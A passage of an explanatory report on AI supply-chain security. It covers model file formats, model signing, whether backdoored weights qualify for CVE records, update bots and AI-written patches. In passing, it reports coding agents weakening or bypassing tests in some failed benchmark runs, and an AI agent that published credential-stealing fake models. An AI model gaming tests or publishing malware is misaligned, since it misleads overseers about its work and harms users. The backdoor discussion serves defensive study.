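PyTorch's default restricted mode doesn't protect programs that open pickle files in other ways, such as with joblib, a Python tool for saving models. The mode itself can also have flaws, such as CVE-2025-32434.

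### Moving to safetensors

In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. Qin and colleagues found them in 9.3% of similarly popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The second figure suggests that most publishers of popular new models now use other formats, but it excludes older repositories, which may still contain pickle files.

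A repository can contain both pickle and safetensors files. Publishers often keep the old pickle file when they add a safetensors copy, and people who fine-tune a model sometimes include their training settings as a pickle file. A team that wants the security benefit of safetensors therefore has to make sure its software doesn't load the pickle files.

Safetensors also doesn't secure the other files in a repository, such as chat templates and Python code. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes an AI agent that JFrog discovered. The agent published fake models with Python files that stole passwords and keys. These files could run if a user loaded the model with `trust_remote_code` turned on. One fake model had no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it, but the company disabled all 13 repositories the same day.

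Leaving `trust_remote_code` off helps only if the library enforces the setting. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reports three flaws in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models, that let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it. These flaws have CVE records, so an ordinary vulnerability scanner can find the vulnerable library even though a scan of the weights would find nothing wrong.

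A safetensors file can hold a model that someone has trained to misbehave in certain situations. A search for hidden code won't find this because the behavior comes from the model's weights.

### Signing models

Nguyen and colleagues cite a proposal by Meiklejohn and others to sign models, as some publishers already sign software. The publisher calculates a hash for each file and signs the list of hashes with a secret key. A user can check the signature with the matching public key and compare the listed hashes with those of the downloaded files. If someone has replaced a file or changed a chat template, the check fails, provided the signature covers every file in the repository.

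A signature shows who published a model and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show that the model is safe, because an attacker can sign a malicious model with their own key. Users therefore need to know which publisher's key to expect, and their software has to refuse models that fail the check.

Signatures also don't carry over when someone fine-tunes a model or converts it to safetensors, because the changed files no longer match the original signature. Whoever made the new version has to sign it, and users have to decide whether they trust that person as well as the original publisher.

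## Whether a flaw in model weights can have a CVE record

A model can behave in ways that help an attacker even when its file contains no hidden code. Changes too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier mistake a photograph of a stop sign for a speed limit sign. A language model may repeat private text from its training data if prompted in the right way. Someone who tampers with the training data can plant a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as an unusual phrase.

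A CVE record for a flaw that a model learned in training would let people search their inventories for that model. The CVE rules allow a record for a backdoor and probably for some leaks of training data, but most adversarial inputs are unlikely to qualify.

### What the CVE rules allow

The CVE Program's current rules, which took effect on 25 August 2026, define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also covers "a set of conditions or behaviors" that allows someone to violate a security policy, even an unstated one, and it doesn't require a faulty line of code. Numbering authorities can't refuse a CVE number just because the product is a model, since the rules forbid them to decide on the type of technology alone and list AI and machine learning as examples.

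Under the CVE rules, getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection technique doesn't normally count as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. A spam filter built on a trained model is one such technique, since people expect some spam to get through. An authority could apply the same reasoning to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training.

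Leaked training data fits the definition better, because a model that gives a stranger somebody's password harms confidentiality in the ordinary sense. The person reporting it would still need to show a particular leak from a particular model, because the general tendency of models to memorise text is not a specific instance of a weakness.

Under a separate rule for backdoors, the authority may choose to count products that someone has "modified to become malicious" as vulnerabilities, and the examples include trojan horses and backdoors. A respected model that an intruder had altered could therefore qualify. General-purpose malicious code never counts, so a fake model that somebody uploaded only to steal passwords probably wouldn't qualify. Flaws that researchers plant deliberately for study don't qualify either, which excludes most of the backdoored models that academics publish.

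Every CVE record must name an affected product, and a public model with a publisher, a name and a specific revision can serve as one. The record should also give the version that fixes the flaw, but numbering authorities should assign a CVE ID whether or not a fix exists. If an authority makes a good-faith effort and still can't decide whether to assign an ID, under the CVE rules it should assign one.

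### The CVE Program's unfinished AI playbook

The rules leave a lot to judgement, and the CVE Program has been trying to write more specific guidance for AI. It set up a working group in August 2024, according to *No CVE, No Problem*, a blog post by the security company Zafran. The group surveyed opinion on which AI flaws should get a CVE number and got "surprisingly mixed results", according to the program's January minutes (CVE Program, 2025).

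The group's first guidance was a blog post, which the CVE Program (2025) published on 18 February, with a longer playbook to follow. By the end of April the group had a first draft ready for review and was proposing AI tags for CVE records, according to the next minutes from the CVE Program (2025). These tags would make it much easier to count AI-related records, which researchers now have to identify by reading descriptions.

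In October 2025 the CVE Program's Board discussed a draft playbook for organisations that release products containing AI. It covered flaws in loading model files and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read. The working group stressed that most problems arise in the applications that use models rather than in the models themselves. Board members had not decided whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post, and they wanted it to distinguish vulnerabilities more precisely from weaknesses and exploits.

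The playbook apparently hasn't come out since. The August 2026 rules recommend six other documents to authorities, and the notes from the CVE Program's July 2026 forum, which concern the use of AI to find flaws in software, don't mention a playbook. Neither absence proves that it is unpublished, but an authority handling a backdoored model today seems to have only the general rules and a blog post for guidance.

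### NVIDIA's case against records for models

NVIDIA, which publishes both models and the software for running them, makes the fullest argument against giving models their own CVE records. Its *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* sorts proposed records into three groups. Some describe flaws in the software around a model. Others describe tampering with files or data on their way to the user, which NVIDIA would leave to supply-chain checks. The rest describe statistical properties of models, such as memorising data or being open to adversarial inputs.

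NVIDIA would ask two questions before giving a model a number:

1. Did the model fail at its intended function in a way that violates a security property?
2. Is the problem specific enough to this model that a number would help users find and fix it?

NVIDIA thinks a flaw in model weights should almost never have a CVE record. Someone with unlimited access to any model can copy its behaviour by asking enough questions, or search for inputs it gets wrong. A record for each model would only repeat that models have these properties, and a security team couldn't do anything with the alert.

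NVIDIA compares a model to a database to explain where the fault lies. In an SQL injection attack, an attacker types database commands into a form, and a careless application passes them to the database. The database runs them as designed, so the application gets the CVE record. On this view, an application is likewise at fault if it lets strangers send unlimited queries to a model or acts on the model's answers without checking them.

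The comparison works only if developers have a safe way to use the component. With a database they do, because they can send the command and the user's text separately. Language models read instructions and data as one stream of text, and developers have no equally dependable way to keep them apart. Under the CVE rules, if a product has a secure way of using another product's functionality, each application that uses it insecurely gets its own CVE number. If no secure way exists, authorities must assign a single number for the problem. The rules therefore support NVIDIA's position when an application could have protected itself, but they don't settle the cases where it couldn't.

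The argument is also weaker for models that people can download. NVIDIA wants the surrounding system to prevent leaks of training data, through measures such as query monitoring and differential privacy. But nobody can monitor the queries of a person who runs the model on their own computer. Developers usually apply differential privacy by adding noise during training, which limits how much the model learns from any one record. This changes the weights, so it would be a repair to the model rather than to the surrounding system.

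NVIDIA allows one possible exception, for a deliberately planted backdoor. The poisoned weights are then a distinct file with a reproducible fault that other models don't share, so the answer to both questions can be yes. Even then, NVIDIA often prefers checks on where the data and the file came from. Such checks can stop an organisation from installing a bad model, but they do little to alert one that has already installed it.

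### OpenAI's policy

OpenAI is a CVE numbering authority for its own products, and its policy is narrower than the CVE rules. The policy excludes problems of model behaviour or content, including jailbreaks, false statements and policy bypasses, which OpenAI asks people to report through other channels (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI generally assigns CVE numbers to flaws in software it distributes, even if the user has to act to fix them, but generally not to flaws on its own servers.

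A practical reason to leave out server-side flaws is that when a company repairs its own server, customers have nothing to install and scanners have nothing to look for. Customers might still want to know that a repaired flaw had exposed their data. The CVE format has a tag for products that exist only as hosted services, so OpenAI chose to leave these flaws out and was not required to by the rules.

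The policy doesn't mention backdoors. A backdoor in weights that OpenAI distributed might count as a flaw in distributed software, or as excluded model behaviour.

OpenAI's refusal also need not be final. If a flaw is already public and the authority with the first chance to assign a number has said in advance that it won't, a higher body in the CVE Program must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If it finds one, it must direct another authority to assign the number within 72 hours of learning of the refusal. Someone who disagreed with OpenAI about a published flaw could therefore ask the higher body to review it, although most jailbreaks would probably be rejected again under the rule on imperfect techniques.

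### A CVE record for a classifier's behaviour

At least one CVE record already covers learned behaviour. It concerns Proofpoint's email filtering service, which used a trained classifier to score each message and put the scores in the email headers, where recipients could read them. Researchers collected enough scores to train a copy of the classifier, studied the copy to learn which words earned good scores, and used the results to write malicious emails that the real filter would let through.

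The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) records the flaw in the usual form. It lists the product as Proofpoint Email Protection, not the classifier, and the affected range as "through 2019-09-08", a date instead of a version number. NIST classified the weakness as "Incorrect Comparison", a general category for code that compares two things wrongly, which gives the reader little idea of what happened.

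Supporters of CVE records for models can point out that the flaw was in the model's behaviour and that the CVE system could handle it. NVIDIA could reply that the record names the application, and that the application had its own flaw because it exposed the scores, which Proofpoint could stop doing. The second reading seems closer to the facts. Someone reporting the same attack today would also have to address the rule on imperfect detection, and the exposed scores would be their best argument that the flaw is specific.

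The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), a separate catalogue of failures in AI systems, has its own entry for the case, AVID-2023-V009. The entry mainly describes the technique, which is useful to a researcher, and links to the CVE record for the rest. A scanner would need an exact product and version, which in this case it would get from the CVE record, if at all.

### The case for shared identifiers

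*Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026), by the security company Palo Alto Networks, argues that the CVE system should expand to catalogue backdoored models and poisoned datasets and give them identifiers. The paper argues that attacks on models can go unnoticed for a long time because most security tools look for predictable faults in code, while a model's outputs are probabilistic. Security teams already use CVE numbers in their tools and procedures, so the company expects an extension of that system to reach them faster than a new one would.

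Palo Alto Networks says these harmful files fall outside the CVE Program's traditional scope, which covers flaws rather than malicious components. This is true in practice but somewhat overstates the limits in the program's rules, which already allow a CVE number for a product that someone has modified to be malicious. The rules' revision history shows no change to that provision since 2024. A poisoned dataset is a harder case, because it does nothing until someone trains a model on it.

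Zafran makes the more practical point that AI-specific problems take longer to fix after discovery when they have no shared identifiers. If three companies give the same backdoor different names, a customer can't tell whether there are three problems or one. The point about names holds even though both companies sell security products and would benefit from a larger catalogue, just as NVIDIA would benefit from fewer records against its models.

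Researchers have also asked whether the existing CVE system can cover flaws in model weights. In their talk *Identifying and Assigning AI Model Vulnerabilities* at VulnCon, a conference on vulnerability records, Kian and Ferguson (2025) of the American research institute RAND compared flaws in AI models with the categories used for software. They presented two newer disclosure frameworks as possible alternatives but gave no data on how well any of the frameworks worked.

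### AI entries among existing records and weakness types

So far, the CVE list has few records about attacks on AI itself. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a group of AI agents to sort about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025, with some agents proposing categories and others criticising the proposals. About 1.05% of the records (roughly 1,340) concerned ordinary flaws in the software and other components that AI systems rely on. Another 0.52% (roughly 670) concerned attacks aimed at AI itself, and most of these dated from 2024 onwards.

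The second number is sensitive to mistakes because the group is so small. If the agents wrongly put 0.3% of the other records into it, those would make up about 380 of the 670. The number is also weak evidence about weights, since a record of prompt injection in a chat application could count as an attack on AI even though it names the application. Maugeri found that several attack types on NIST's standard list were under-represented, and suggests using full advisories as well as CVE records because the records often have too little detail to classify.

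The vocabulary for such records is also limited. Authorities should classify each flaw with an entry from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of the kinds of mistake that lead to vulnerabilities. Version 4.20 of April 2026 added a category for AI, and CWE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* lists four entries in it. The last column below is an interpretation and not part of the list.

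| Entry | Weakness | Where a repair would usually go |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-1039 | Poor detection or handling of adversarial changes to an input | The model, or checks on its inputs |
| CWE-1426 | Poor validation of a generative model's output | The application |
| CWE-1427 | Failure to make input safe before it enters a prompt | The application |
| CWE-1434 | Insecure settings for running a generative model | The configuration |

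Only the first entry is mainly about what a model learned. None of the four describes a planted backdoor or leaked training data, so an authority would have to use a general software entry for either, much as NIST did for Proofpoint.

The CWE program acknowledges that it is still hard to separate attacks on AI from the weaknesses that make them possible. Prompt injection, for example, is something an attacker does, and people disagree about which mistake allows it. CWE's position is closer to that of people who support CVE records for models than to NVIDIA's, because it defines most weaknesses by insecure behaviour, largely regardless of whether that behaviour came from code, configuration or data.

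### A backdoored model and three derivatives

Both sides accept that a deliberate backdoor is the best candidate for a record, so it makes a fair test. Suppose that `example-lab/base-7b`, the invented base model from the AI-BOM example, has a backdoor. Whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase, the model answers "yes" to any yes-or-no question. Other people have made three models from it:

- `pump-faults-7b` is a fine-tuned version, which its makers trained further on reports about pumps.
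- `base-7b-4bit` is a quantised version, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory.
- `blend-7b` is a merged version, whose weights are an average of the base model's and another model's.

A much simplified backdoor shows why the three can turn out differently. Let the model misbehave whenever this score is above zero:

```text
score = w × t + b        t = 1 if the phrase is present, otherwise 0
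```

In the base model, *w* is 6.1 and *b* is −3.9, so the score is −3.9 for ordinary prompts and 2.2 for prompts with the phrase.

Fine-tuning changes a weight such as *w* in proportion to its input, *t*. The pump reports never contain the phrase, so *t* is always 0 and fine-tuning on them can change only *b*. Quantisation rounds both numbers. Merging with a clean model, for which *w* is 0 and *b* is the same, shrinks *w* in proportion to the clean model's share of the average.

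| Model | *w* | *b* | Score with the phrase | Backdoor works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.1 | −3.9 | 2.2 | Yes |
| Fine-tuned | 6.1 | −4.5 | 1.6 | Yes |
| Quantised to whole numbers | 6 | −4 | 2 | Yes |
| Merged, 80% base | 4.88 | −3.9 | 0.98 | Yes |
| Merged, 50% base | 3.05 | −3.9 | −0.85 | No |

In a real model, the trigger's words also appear separately in ordinary text, and each weight helps process many different inputs, so further training can accidentally weaken or remove a backdoor. Rounding many weights at once can also push a score from just below zero to just above it, making a quantised copy misbehave where the original didn't. Descent from a backdoored model is therefore a good reason to test a derivative, but it doesn't prove that the derivative is affected.

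### Which derivatives belong in the record

In simplified form, a record for the example might look like this. The CVE Program sets aside numbers beginning with CVE-1900 for examples.

```json
{
  "cveId": "CVE-1900-0001",
  "affected": [
    {"product": "example-lab/base-7b",
     "version": "a81d40c2...", "status": "affected"},
    {"product": "example-org/pump-faults-7b",
     "version": "3f9c1e7a...", "status": "unknown"},
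    {"product": "example-org/base-7b-4bit",
     "version": "77b02d19...", "status": "unknown"},
    {"product": "example-org/blend-7b",
     "version": "c4e85f30...", "status": "unknown"}
  ]
}
```

The base model passes NVIDIA's second question easily. A team whose inventory includes that exact revision can find it and stop using it.

The derivatives are more difficult, and the first problem is finding them. All three have different hashes from the base model, so a search for the original file misses them. The `ancestors` field of an AI-BOM would show the connection if their makers had filled it in. Without that entry, somebody with both files could compare the weights, since a fine-tuned or quantised copy usually stays close to its original. A merged model is harder to recognise, especially if it combines several others.

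If investigators know the trigger, they can test each derivative for it. If the trigger still works 1% of the time, 300 independent tests have about a 95% chance of activating it at least once (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). The tests cover only the wording they tried, and a similar phrase might work more often.

Testing can't clear a model of a backdoor if the testers don't know the trigger. Language models read text as word fragments called tokens, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion possible three-token triggers. A machine that tried 1,000 a second would need about 4,000 years to try them all. Methods that examine the weights can narrow the search, but failing to find a trigger doesn't prove that there isn't one.

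The rules allow a record to list a product's status as "unknown" indefinitely if nobody has investigated it. Scanner developers would then have to choose between alerting on every unknown derivative, which could cause many false alarms, and ignoring them all. This choice matters a lot for a popular base model, which can have many derivatives. Nguyen and colleagues found 100 derivatives of a single image-recognition model.

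It also isn't clear whether the four models should share one CVE number. Products that are vulnerable because they share the same code must share a number, but an authority that isn't sure whether they do should assign separate ones. The rules don't explain whether weights count as code. A quantised copy is arguably the same model in a different format, but a model only half derived from the original may not be. Authorities don't seem to apply the rule uniformly even to source code. In the ShadowMQ case, Modular's server got its own CVE number for code borrowed from vLLM and nearly identical to the original.

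### Why retraining is not a patch

The urllib3 maintainers fixed the decompression flaw by changing the code that unpacked responses, and other developers could read and test the change. `base-7b` has no comparable place to edit. Its backdoor may depend on small contributions from millions of weights that also support useful behavior.

The publisher could train the model again from the beginning without the poisoned data, if it can identify that data. A common rule of thumb puts the cost of training at six operations for each weight and each token of training text. For seven billion weights and two trillion tokens:

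```text
6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²² operations
```

A GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 58,000 hours, and a thousand of them would need about two and a half days. A large laboratory can afford that, but the people who made the derivatives mostly can't, and they don't have the training data.

The result would also be a different model. Training starts from random numbers and depends on the order of the data, so a second run gives different weights even on nearly the same data. The new model might answer many ordinary questions differently, and users would have to repeat the tests they relied on when they decided to trust the old one.

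Fine-tuning the existing model on examples that pair the trigger with correct answers takes less compute. In the simplified backdoor above, *t* would be 1 in some of the training data, so the training could reduce *w*. But the publisher has to know the trigger first, and the training might correct the model's behavior for that phrase while similar phrases still set off the backdoor. Under the CVE rules, an authority may give what remains after an incomplete fix a new number as a separate vulnerability, or keep it under the old one.

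Even a perfect repair of `base-7b` wouldn't repair the models derived from it. The makers of `pump-faults-7b` would have to repeat their fine-tuning on the new base, assuming they had kept their data and settings, and the makers of the other two would have to quantise or merge again. Each maker would also have to test the new model. This is more work than updating a library, where a developer can often change one version number and rebuild.

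The closest thing to a fixed version of one of these models may be an older version. If the poisoned data entered late in training and the publisher kept an earlier copy of the weights, an organisation running the model can go back to that copy, though it will be less capable. Otherwise, the organisation has to switch to an unrelated model or keep the trigger from reaching the current one. A filter on incoming prompts can block a known trigger phrase, at least until somebody finds another wording that works.

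## How updates and patches are produced automatically

Ordinary libraries are easier to repair than model weights, and they can be fixed in three ways. Users can upgrade to a newer version that contains the fix, or someone can backport the fix to the version they already run. If no fix exists, someone has to write a new patch. Update bots handle the upgrades, and AI systems now do a growing part of the work of writing new patches.

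The flaw in PyTorch's safe loading mode shows how the first two differ. Version 2.6.0 fixed it but also included every other change since version 2.5, which PyTorch (2025) puts at 3,892 commits from 520 contributors. One of those changes made the restricted mode the default, which broke some programs that had loaded their models without trouble.

A backport would bring only the repair. A developer takes the commit that fixed the flaw, applies it to the 2.5.1 source code, rebuilds the library and runs its tests. The version-control program Git can copy the change automatically if the surrounding lines are the same in both versions. If they differ, Git reports a conflict and a person has to work out how to make the repair in the older code. A change that copies without a conflict can still fail, for instance because it calls a function that the older version lacks.

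Linux distributors backport security fixes for their customers. A team that backports PyTorch fixes on its own has to compile PyTorch for each one. Update bots don't help, because they only choose among versions already published.

### What an update bot does

Dependabot and Renovate, the two best-known bots, follow roughly the same procedure for a security update:

```text
for each alert that has a fixed version:
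    candidate = lowest version with the fix
    if the other packages' requirements allow candidate:
        open a pull request
        run the project's tests
        if the tests pass and the merge rule allows it:
            merge
    else:
        report an error
```

This description is simplified, and the two tools differ in the details. Renovate, for example, opens a security update immediately, even if the project schedules its ordinary updates monthly.

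The check against the other packages is called dependency solving. GitHub's *Dependabot errors* describes a project that uses package A, which accepts only 1.0 releases of package B. If B has a flaw that its maintainers fixed in version 2.0.0, the bot can't update B alone and has to find a newer version of A that accepts the fixed B. Dependabot does this for npm, the JavaScript package collection. In other collections, including Python's, it can't update an indirect dependency if the package that requires it would also have to change, so the alert stays open without a proposed update.

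Dependabot also stops when ten of its security pull requests are open, and it pauses when maintainers no longer respond to them.

The tests come from the project itself. Some pull requests also show a compatibility score, which is the percentage of test runs that passed when other public projects made the same update. A score of 95% is encouraging, but if most of those projects are websites, it is weak evidence that the update will work on a server that runs models on GPUs.

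After an update passes its tests, a merge rule determines whether it is accepted automatically. A common rule accepts an update if only the last part of the version number changes, as from 2.6.0 to 2.6.1, because by convention such releases contain only backward-compatible bug fixes. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies of Java packages that found incompatible changes in these releases too. A rule can also impose a waiting period, which allows time for a malicious release to be discovered before it is merged.

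### How often projects accept the updates

*Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (2022) found that projects merged more than 70% of Dependabot's pull requests, and 74.53% of those that fixed a security flaw. An earlier study found that projects merged 65.42% of security updates. The difference may only reflect which projects each study selected.

Half of the accepted routine updates were merged within about four hours. Security updates took longer, whether or not the project also used Dependabot for routine updates. Few merges were fully automatic. According to Tanaka and colleagues, the same research found that separate auto-merge tools accepted 8.17% of Dependabot's pull requests.

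None of these figures is specific to machine-learning projects. The high merge rates probably don't apply to most of the 52 language-model repositories that Liu and colleagues studied, since the security fixes they found were in only nine of them.

### Updates that break a program

*BUMP* (2024) is a collection of 571 dependency updates that each broke a Java project's build. In each case, the project built successfully before the update and failed to build after it, with only one dependency's version changed. In 243 of the cases, the project no longer compiled. *Breaking-Good* (2024) traced 116 of those 243 failures to a change in the updated library, such as a removed function, and 38 to another package that the library depends on.

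Every update in the collection failed, so the collection can't show how often updates fail in general. In *When Should Dependency Updates Invoke Repair Agents?*, Fan, Yin and Chen (2026) examined 497 update pull requests and found that 72 (14.5%) needed real repair work. They found the pull requests by searching for words such as "fix" and "rollback", so the share among ordinary updates is probably lower.

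Most updates therefore need no repair, and running a coding agent on each one would waste money. Fan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to rank the updates using little more than their titles. The top fifth of the ranking contained 37 of the 72 updates that needed repair. An agent that examined only that fifth would check 2.7 updates for each one that needed repair, compared with 6.9 if it checked them all, but it would miss the other 35 that needed repair.

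### A blocked update in an inference server

A server with a normal installation of vLLM 0.7.3 was still exposed to malicious model files in April 2025, when the PyTorch flaw became public. vLLM's maintainers had tried to block such files by turning on PyTorch's restricted mode, but OSV's *GHSA-ggpf-24jw-3fcw* (2025) explains that this didn't work with PyTorch versions before 2.6.0, and a normal installation included 2.5.1.

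Suppose the server also uses xFormers 0.0.29, a library of fast routines for language models. Its ready-built files require PyTorch 2.5.1, according to NewReleases' *github facebookresearch/xformers v0.0.29*. Finally, the organisation has an extension of its own, which it compiled for PyTorch 2.5.1 and CUDA 12.1. The requirements are:

```text
security fix       torch >= 2.6.0
vLLM 0.7.3         torch == 2.5.1
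xFormers 0.0.29    torch == 2.5.1
own extension      none stated
```

No version of PyTorch meets the first three requirements. Dependabot would have to change vLLM and xFormers as well, which it doesn't do for a Python package included only as a dependency of vLLM. Dependabot reports that it cannot update PyTorch to a version without the flaw.

The OSV record also lists vLLM itself as vulnerable before version 0.8.0, so an alert for vLLM could lead the bot to propose 0.8.0, which uses PyTorch 2.6.0. This works if the project's requirements file names only vLLM. If the file also pins PyTorch at 2.5.1, the bot has to change both lines in one pull request. GitHub's option to group security updates can help, since both packages have alerts. xFormers has no alert, so if the file pins its version too, a person will probably have to edit that line.

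The organisation's own extension is harder because it has no stated requirement, so the solver can't detect a conflict. The installation succeeds, but the extension fails when the server tries to load it. vLLM's installation guide *GPU* warns that compiled GPU code may not work with a different CUDA or PyTorch version, or even with the same PyTorch version built with different settings. Some builds of PyTorch 2.6 changed such a setting, and PyTorch's developers asked extension makers to rebuild their extensions to match.

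| Component | Before | After | Who can make the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 2.5.1 | 2.6.0 | Bot, if vLLM allows it |
| vLLM | 0.7.3 | 0.8.0 | Bot, from vLLM's own alert |
| xFormers | 0.0.29 | A build for PyTorch 2.6.0 | Installer, or a person if the file fixes the version |
| Own extension | Built for PyTorch 2.5.1 and CUDA 12.1 | Rebuilt for the new pair | The organisation's developers |
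| NVIDIA driver | Supports CUDA 12.1 | Must support the new CUDA version | Whoever runs the host |

A bot's test run may not reveal the broken extension either. If the test machine has no GPU, the tests will usually skip the code that needs one.

vLLM's maintainers face the same problem each time PyTorch has a new release. vLLM's instructions for them list what has to change together: PyTorch, its companion libraries for images and audio, the CUDA version, and other packages built on PyTorch, such as xFormers. The first build with a new combination can take more than five hours. The maintainers test PyTorch's release candidates, because if they find a problem after the final release, they have to wait for the next one or write a workaround.

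The installer can also introduce errors. PyPI carries only one CUDA build of each PyTorch release, and the others are on a separate site. On some ARM-based servers, pip could replace a GPU build with a CPU-only build without warning. A PyTorch post describes a vLLM script that prevents this by deleting every PyTorch requirement from vLLM's files before installation, but this also removes the information a bot would need to detect a conflict.

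These constraints are loosening. PyTorch 2.8 introduced a limited set of functions that stay the same across releases for compiled extensions. xFormers has used this interface since version 0.0.34, released in January 2026, so a build for PyTorch 2.10 also works with later versions, according to NewReleases' *github facebookresearch/xformers v0.0.34*. According to vLLM's current guide, users still need to compile it from source to use a different CUDA version or their own copy of PyTorch.

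### AI agents that repair code after an update

When an update breaks a program, a coding agent can try to adapt the program to the new version. *Update from Hell* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 203 real updates from five package collections. Each agent received the pre-update project and an instruction to upgrade one dependency, and had an hour to change the code. Hidden tests then checked the result.

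Luo and colleagues started with 4,660 pull requests and kept only those that passed four checks:

| Update | Developer's repair | Updated tests | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Pass |
| Yes | No | Yes | Fail |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Pass |
| No | Yes | Yes | Fail |

The second row shows that the update causes a failure, and the third shows that the developer's repair fixes it. The last row excludes tasks that an agent could pass without doing the update.

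The best agent, GitHub's Copilot CLI with the model GPT-5.5, completed 100 of the 203 tasks (49.3%). All ten combinations of agent and model failed the same 65 tasks. Extra instructions to read migration guides and look for all affected code raised the best result by 15%, to about 115 tasks. Stronger models have come out since, so these results probably understate what agents can do now. Only ten tasks were in Python, and the best agent completed six of them.

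Many of the agents' failed changes looked plausible. The most common problem in the 1,262 failed runs was an incomplete migration (36.5%), where the agent updated some parts of the program and missed others. In 31.5%, the adapted program ran but did the wrong thing. In one of these tasks, a database query that added one to the largest possible whole number should have produced an error after the update. An agent could make the program compile without noticing that this behaviour had changed. In 71 runs (5.6%), the agent weakened or bypassed tests. A run could have several labels, and AI models assigned them with only moderate initial agreement, so the shares are approximate.

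Agents also choose dependency versions when they write new code. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) found that, in public pull requests, 2.5% of the dependency versions that agents added or updated to had a known vulnerability, compared with 1.6% for people. A patched version was already available for 86.58% of the agents' vulnerable choices. Scanning an agent's pull request would catch vulnerable versions before anyone merged them.

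### How AI systems write security patches

If no version contains a fix, as with LMCache in October 2026, somebody has to write one. An AI system that does this usually starts with an input that triggers the flaw, such as a file that crashes the program. It runs the program with that input, traces the bad value back to the line that should have rejected it, and proposes a change. Then it rebuilds the program, tries the same input again and runs the existing tests. Some systems also run the program on thousands of random inputs, a method called fuzzing, or use a second model to look for faults in the change.

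DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, tested such systems in its AI Cyber Challenge. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs, and seven teams' systems had to find and repair them without human help. DARPA reported that in the August 2025 final, the systems together found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced patches for 11.

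Two months later, Google DeepMind announced CodeMender, which combines its Gemini models with debuggers, fuzzing and a model that compares the code before and after a change. It had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, and people had reviewed all of them before submission. This is a better test of usefulness than fixing planted flaws, because the projects' maintainers had to accept the changes.

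By 2026 the largest gains were in finding flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic built to find and fix flaws without human help, found thousands of previously unknown flaws in testing. The article gives no figure for accepted fixes.

At the CVE Program's forum in July 2026, Chris Nims of the bank Capital One said that in everyday use, about 80% of the AI-generated fixes under discussion needed no human changes, though people still reviewed every fix. Nims argued that engineers can spend longer debating whether an attacker could exploit a flaw than it would take to repair it, so much of that debate is unnecessary when fixes are easy to produce.

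The 80% figure was reported without the number of fixes or the kinds of flaw involved. It measures how often reviewers left a fix unchanged, and they may have missed mistakes. Even if they were always right, one fix in five needed work, and nobody knew which ones before the review. Ken Williams of the technology company Broadcom told the same forum that AI can identify a real flaw and still recommend a weak fix.

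### Patches that pass their tests and are still wrong

A patch can pass every check and leave the flaw open. In this invented C program, an attacker can send a name longer than the 256 bytes set aside for it and so overwrite other memory. The patch is the line with the comment:

```c
int read_name(const char *msg, int len) {
    char name[256];
    if (len > 256) return -1;   /* the patch */
    memcpy(name, msg, len);
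    ...
}
```

| Length the sender gives | Before the patch | After the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 40 (existing test) | Works | Works |
| 300 (reported attack) | Overwrites memory | Refused |
| −1 (not tested) | Overwrites memory | Overwrites memory |

A length of −1 passes the new check because it is not greater than 256. But `memcpy`, the function that copies the bytes, can't represent negative lengths, so it treats −1 as a very large positive one. A system that only repeated the reported attack and ran the existing tests would mark this flaw as fixed. Fuzzing, or a reviewer who checked what other values `len` could take, might find the remaining flaw.

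People also write patches that stop the original attack but miss others. vLLM's first fix for malicious models relied on PyTorch's restricted mode, which blocked the original attack file, so the fix would have passed a test with that file. It failed against a file that exploited a flaw in the restricted mode.

Tests can also miss faults that an update introduces. Luo and colleagues cite a case from September 2026 in which an automated dependency upgrade at Spotify passed the company's existing checks, then failed after deployment and affected users. In machine-learning systems, an update can also slightly change a model's answers without failing any test.

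### Too few people to review reports and fixes

Every method described so far ends with a person judging the change, and for open-source libraries that person is often an unpaid maintainer. Security teams and maintainers at the CVE Program's forum said that reports of flaws had risen sharply since AI made flaws easier to find, in some cases at least tenfold. Many said AI also saved them time on tasks such as drafting CVE records, but open-source maintainers tended to report little reduction in manual work.

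The reports have improved, which makes the remaining bad ones harder to spot. Madison Ficorilli of GitHub said that inaccurate AI reports flooded maintainers in the first four months of 2026, but that most reports since then have been valid. According to Cybersecurity Dive (2026), Ficorilli said a maintainer short of time may respond to a convincing report with "OK, this looks valid enough. I'm just going to fix it." The maintainer then changes working code to fix a flaw that may not exist, and update bots deliver the change to the library's users.

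Reports that arrive with a patch could save maintainers work. The CVE Program has given OpenAI and Anthropic temporary authority to issue CVE numbers for flaws their models find. Its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* requires participating companies to have people validate each finding and to include a proposed fix or workaround where feasible. The companies must also answer maintainers' reasonable questions about other ways to fix the flaw. They must leave the fix out if the maintainer has said they don't want proposed fixes, since reviewing a stranger's patch adds work.

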